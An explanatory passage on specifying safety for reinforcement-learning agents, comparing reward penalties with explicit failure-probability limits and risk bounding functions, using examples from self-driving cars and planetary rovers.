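If people already value a harm in a familiar unit, a penalty can be as meaningful as a probability. Knox and colleagues suggest writing a self-driving car's reward in money, as the expected change in profit to everyone affected. They found this more practical than they had expected, because governments have already put considerable effort into valuing safety. For example, the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $11.6 million in 2020. This figure is used to value small reductions in the risk of death, not any particular person's life.

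Suppose a slower route reduces the probability of a death by one in a million. By that valuation, the reduction is worth $11.60. The car should take the slower route if the delay costs everyone involved $5, but not if it costs $20. Anyone can check this reasoning, and the same value of life applies on every route. With a limit on the probability of a death, the car would take the faster route if it met the limit, and the slower route if only the slower one did, whether the delay cost $5 or $20.

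Penalizing failure in the reward also lets the agent weigh risk against the benefit of a journey. Knox and colleagues note that reaching a pharmacy matters more to a passenger who urgently needs medicine than to one who wants a snack. If the reward reflects this, the car could accept slightly more risk for the first passenger. A fixed limit would set the same maximum risk for both.

Such prices are harder to find for other effects of driving. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, lost time and even prison, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to convert these into one unit. Braking late but safely can frighten a passenger without causing measurable damage. Prices can also overlap. If the designer subtracts one amount for a collision and another for repairs, the reward counts damage to the car twice. When they wrote, Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a self-driving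 car on a reward measured in money.

There is even less basis for assigning a number to the loss of a Mars rover. The price of a replacement is easy to state, but it leaves out the lost science, the years of delay and the effect on future missions. People who can't agree on that number may still agree that a 10% chance of losing the rover is too high, even if their reasons differ.

### Letting the limit rise with the reward

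Ayton and Williams want to keep an explicit limit but object to making it constant, arguing that mission designers would accept more risk for a much larger reward. For their underwater vehicle on Europa, the most interesting samples may be near obstacles. With a low limit, the vehicle stays away from the obstacles however valuable the samples are, but with a high limit, it goes close to them even for samples that are only slightly better.

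They therefore replace the constant Δ with a risk bounding function, Δ(x), which gives the largest acceptable failure probability for a policy with expected return x. The constraint becomes

Pr(failure) ≤ Δ(J(π)).

The function never decreases, so a higher return never lowers the permitted risk. It is also concave, so each extra unit of return adds no more to the permitted risk than the one before. Ayton and Williams justify the concavity by arguing that designers are unlikely to accept much more danger for a small improvement on a mission that already has a high reward.

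For example, a designer could allow 0.1 percentage points of risk for each unit of expected return, so that Δ(x) = 0.001x. In the three-route problem, the permitted risk would be 1% for route A, 1.2% for B and 2% for C. Route C has a risk of 3%, so the rover would take B, as it did under the constant limit. If C's return rose from 20 to 30, its permitted risk would rise to 3% and the rover would take it, whereas the constant limit would rule out C whatever its return.

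The permitted risk now depends on the return of the whole policy, which the planner doesn't know until it has finished planning. Ayton and Williams's test for single histories deals with this. For each history without a failure, let S be the probability of surviving all the actions in it, found by multiplying together the survival probabilities of the individual actions. The history passes if

(1 − S)/S ≤ Δ(f),

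where f adds up the discounted average rewards of those actions. For two actions with a 1% risk each, S is 0.9801 and the left-hand side is about 2.03%. With Δ(x) = 0.001x, their average rewards must therefore add up to at least 20.3.

If failed histories count as zero, the average of the left-hand side over all histories equals the policy's failure probability. The average of f is the policy's expected return. Because Δ is concave, the average of the permitted risks can't exceed the risk permitted at the average return. So if every history passes, the policy as a whole satisfies the limit.

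A risk bounding function can be easy to interpret if the reward has a natural unit. Suppose a car's reward is the number of kilometres it travels, a crash ends the run, and the permitted risk is one in a million per kilometre. The constraint then requires the car to travel at least a million kilometres per crash on average. This resembles the measures that regulators use for self-driving cars. It also partly solves the problem of units, because a longer journey is allowed a larger risk of a crash.

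But if the reward scale is arbitrary, the function loses the main advantage of a constant Δ. If a programmer doubles all the rewards without changing the function, the permitted risk for route C rises from 2% to 4%, and the rover takes that route, just as it did under a fixed penalty.

The function also doesn't fully resolve Ayton and Williams's complaint about small gains, because it compares each route with its own allowance, not with the safer alternative. If route B earned only 10.01, its permitted risk would be 1.001%, so the rover would still choose it over A, as it did under the constant limit.

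### The crash rates implied by driving rewards

A penalty also implies an acceptable level of risk, and Knox and colleagues show how to calculate it. They consider a car that can stay parked, complete its journey, or crash halfway. They then find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return.

Suppose staying parked earns 0, completing a 10-kilometre journey earns 100, and crashing halfway earns −1,000. Ten successful journeys make up for one crash, and together with the 5 kilometres before the crash they add up to 105 kilometres. The car therefore does better by driving than by staying parked as long as it crashes less than once every 105 kilometres, even though the penalty for a crash is ten times the reward for a journey. To require a million kilometres per crash, the penalty would have to be about 10 million.

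Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, studied ten in detail, and could calculate the returns they needed for nine. Under seven of the nine rewards, crashing halfway through a drive scored higher than staying parked, so driving would be worthwhile even for a car that was certain to crash. The other two rewards ranked the crash below staying parked. But even under the stricter of the two, driving still scored higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

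These figures are the highest crash rates at which driving is still worthwhile, which may be far from the crash rate of the best policy. If a car can drive safely without losing much reward, even a small penalty may be enough to make it do so. The figures therefore don't predict how often the trained cars would crash. The estimate for drunk teenagers is also rough, and one of the nine publications concerned a racing game, where real standards of safety don't apply.

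The designers may also have had a practical reason for small penalties. Early in training a car crashes often, and with a realistic penalty it might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The eight design teams that described to them how they chose their rewards had all adjusted them by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. These teams probably never intended the penalties to express how many crashes they would accept.

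That makes the results weaker evidence that experts misjudge risk, but stronger evidence that readers can't tell from a penalty how much risk its designer considers acceptable. Setting a limit would have required the designer to state a crash rate, and one crash per 105 kilometres would have alarmed any reader. However, a designer might also loosen a limit by trial and error until the car learned to drive. The limit would still be easy to read, but it would no longer be a considered judgement about safety.

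Designers can also keep penalties and make them interpretable by using Knox and colleagues' calculation to work out the implied crash rate, then publishing it with the reward. They would have to repeat the calculation after every change to the reward, because the implied rate depends on the other rewards as well as the penalty. If completing the journey earned 200 instead of 100, five journeys would make up for one crash, and the acceptable distance per crash would fall from 105 to 55 kilometres.

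### Evidence about people

Neither Knox and colleagues nor Roy and colleagues compared how well people understand penalties and limits. Knox and colleagues examined rewards that experts had written, but had no matching limits from the same experts. Roy and colleagues trained agents with hundreds of combinations of weights, but did not ask designers to predict the results. Ono and colleagues report that stakeholders in space missions prefer explicit limits. This is useful evidence about what people ask for, but people can prefer a number they misunderstand.

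A direct test would give two groups of designers the same task and have one group write a penalty and the other a limit. Each designer would then predict how often the agent will fail, how much reward it will earn, and how both will change if the task changes. The designers who write limits should predict the failure rate more easily because they have just written down its maximum, so that result alone would prove little. A more informative test would check whether they notice a danger missing from the failure set, correctly convert a risk per run into a risk per year, and still endorse their limit after learning how much it reduces the reward.
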